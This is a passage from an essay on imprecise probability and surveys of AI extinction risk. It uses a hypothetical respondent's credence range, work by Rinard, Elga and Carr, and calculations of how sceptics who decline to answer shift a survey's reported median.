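Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, gives the usual test, under which a claim about a person's confidence is determinately true only if it is true on every function in their set, and indeterminate if it is true on some and false on others. The test for meaningfulness is similar, but it checks a statement across different notations for one opinion, like Celsius and Fahrenheit for one temperature. The functions in Omar's set are rival opinions, none of which he has settled on. This is therefore an additional test, which a statement can fail even on a shared probability scale.

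The asteroid comparison assumes that Omar accepts 0.004% as the chance of extinction by asteroid before 2100. That figure was the tournament experts' median for extinction from all causes outside human control.

| Statement about extinction by AI before 2100 | If 0.1% | If 10% | Result for Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is at least 1 in 2,000 likely | True | True | True |
| It is at least 5% likely | False | True | Indeterminate |
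| It is likelier than extinction by asteroid (0.004%) | True | True | True |
| It is likelier than the median superforecaster thought (0.38%) | False | True | Indeterminate |
| It is at least 50% likely | False | False | False |

Omar can't say whether he agrees with the 5% in the headlines, but he is definitely more worried about AI than about asteroids. Even at the bottom of his range, he considers AI 25 times as likely as asteroids to cause extinction.

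Comparing ranges isn't always this easy. Rinard points out that two events can have the same range even though the person is definitely more confident in one of them, because every function in the set assigns that one a higher probability. Ranges can also hide ratios. Suppose Omar has no settled probability of catastrophe under slow AI progress, but is sure that rapid progress would multiply it by five. His ranges might be 0.02% to 2% under slow progress and 0.1% to 10% under rapid progress. From the four endpoints alone, the ratio could be anything from 0.05 to 500, although it is exactly 5 on every function in his set. A survey that collected only ranges would miss this, so it should ask for the ratio directly.

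Lohn's triplets lose some of the same information. Smith (2022), in *Respecting evidence*, explains that dividing up the ignorance in every possible way turns a triplet into a set of probabilities, which for the die run from 1/6 to 4/6. Smith prefers the triplet because it represents a total lack of evidence more simply, with one assignment instead of infinitely many probability functions. But Judea Pearl, in *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, objects that such models can't express judgements about which of two probabilities is larger. If Omar knew only that AI was more likely than engineered pathogens to cause extinction, Belief and Plausibility couldn't record that, whereas a set could leave out every function that didn't give AI the higher probability.

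A range can also guide some decisions. If a safety measure is worth its cost whenever the risk is at least 1 in 2,000, Omar should support it, but if it is worthwhile only above 1%, his opinion doesn't settle whether he should. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly favour policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. One reader replied that such policies should also help if the risk is high. The test supports this reply, because it requires a policy to do well at both ends of the range.

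Elga, in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, argues that holding a range of probabilities leads to bad choices. For example, someone might be offered two bets on a coin of unknown bias, one that loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and another that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Taking both guarantees $5, but someone with a wide range for heads might decline each bet when it was offered. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elga has since acknowledged that some decision rules for imprecise credences forbid declining both. If people are undecided, a survey should record that, even if being undecided costs them money.

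### Where does a range end?

A range has two exact endpoints, which may be no easier to justify than one exact number. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, asks what evidence could support a range of 0.2 to 0.8 over one of 0.2 to 0.80001. Carr concludes that vague evidence makes it rational at most to be uncertain about which credence to have, not to have a credence that is itself a range. But Carr allows that ranges may describe actual people better, and surveys study actual people.

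The endpoints are still a problem for description, since Omar probably has no exact point at which his indecision begins. Rinard's solution is to use a range only to rule numbers out. On this reading, "0.1% to 10%" means that no number outside the range is Omar's credence, and leaves open the status of the numbers inside it. "0.05% to 20%" is just as accurate but less specific. The statements marked true in the table are still true, but we can no longer call "at least 5%" indeterminate, because the range leaves open whether it is.

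Rinard has a good argument that even a person who knows nothing about AI should not give a range of 0% to 100% for the probability that it will kill everyone. Imagine an urn with a million marbles, all green except one, and another whose colours nobody has told you about. You should be more confident of drawing green from the first, so your probability of drawing green from the second has to be below 99.9999%. Likewise, people who say they have no idea whether AI will kill everyone are surely less confident that it will than that a draw from the first urn will be green. Their range should therefore also stay below 99.9999%.

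A range of 0% to 100% would also never change in response to evidence. Suppose some evidence is ten times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. It multiplies the odds of extinction by ten, which leaves 0% and 100% where they are, and the range still includes every probability in between. The same evidence would shift Omar's range from 0.1–10% to about 1–53%.

### What happens when sceptics decline to answer

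Omar will write a number if the form requires one. The philosopher Mark Kaplan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observed that naming 0.8 when forced to hardly shows a reason to choose it. *Should you go with your best guess?* likewise argues that a forced best guess needn't be what a person actually believes. The guess may not even be in the middle of the person's range. Narayanan and Kapoor note that ordinary scoring rules reward a forecaster with a spread of estimates for reporting the mean, though the median might better express what the forecaster believes. If Omar gave equal weight to every order of magnitude in his range, the median would be 1% and the mean about 2.1%.

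He might instead accept Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism and leave the answer blank. If sceptics do this more often than others, the median rises without anybody changing their mind. Suppose five people would answer 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20%, which gives a median of 1%. If the two with the lowest estimates decline to answer, the published median is 5%.

For a larger survey, let s be the percentage of people who decline. If all of them would have given low answers, the whole group's median is at percentile 100(50 − s)/(100 − s) of the published answers. If all of them would have given high answers, it is at percentile 100 × 50/(100 − s). In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, answers to the long-run question that were at least 5% but less than 10% spanned about the 42nd to the 62nd percentile.

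| Share who decline | Whole group's median if they were all low | Whole group's median if they were all high |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47th percentile: at least 5%, below 10% | 53rd percentile: at least 5%, below 10% |
| 10% | 44th percentile: at least 5%, below 10% | 56th percentile: at least 5%, below 10% |
| 20% | 37.5th percentile: below 5% | 62.5th percentile: 10% or more |
| 30% | 29th percentile: below 5% | 71st percentile: 10% or more |

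Even if everyone who declined were a sceptic, the median would stay at 5% or more until about 13% of the group had declined. AI Impacts reports that at least 95% of respondents answered each kind of question about extinction, so the real survey was well within that limit. If many sceptical researchers refused to give a number, the share declining could easily exceed it.

This calculation assumes that everyone who left the box empty has a number in mind. That is true of someone who has a credence but won't reveal it, and a larger payment might persuade them to. An undecided person like Omar has no number to reveal, so paying him more would only produce a guess. The survey would do better to offer "can't say" as an answer when it asks people to compare extinction with a reference draw. Suppose 40 people in 100 think extinction is likelier than a one-in-twenty draw, 35 think it is less likely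 and 25 can't say. Whether the median is above 5% is indeterminate, because it depends on how the 25 would decide. The statement "At least 40% think extinction is likelier than that draw" is true however they would decide.

Lohn's methods differ greatly in how they treat such people. An expert who admits total ignorance has the triplet [0, 0, 1]. Adding this expert changes nothing under Dempster's or Yager's rule, which seems right because the expert has nothing to contribute. Logarithmic pooling fails if another expert claims no ignorance, because every entry of the pooled triplet then has zero as a factor.

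People who are only partly undecided could give a lowest and a highest figure. The median of the group's single answers would then lie between the median of the low figures and the median of the high ones, whichever number each person picked from their range. If five researchers give ranges of 0.01–1%, 0.1–10%, 1–5%, exactly 5% and 10–50%, the low figures have a median of 1% and the high figures a median of 5%. An organiser could report that the median is between 1% and 5% without making anyone choose a single number.
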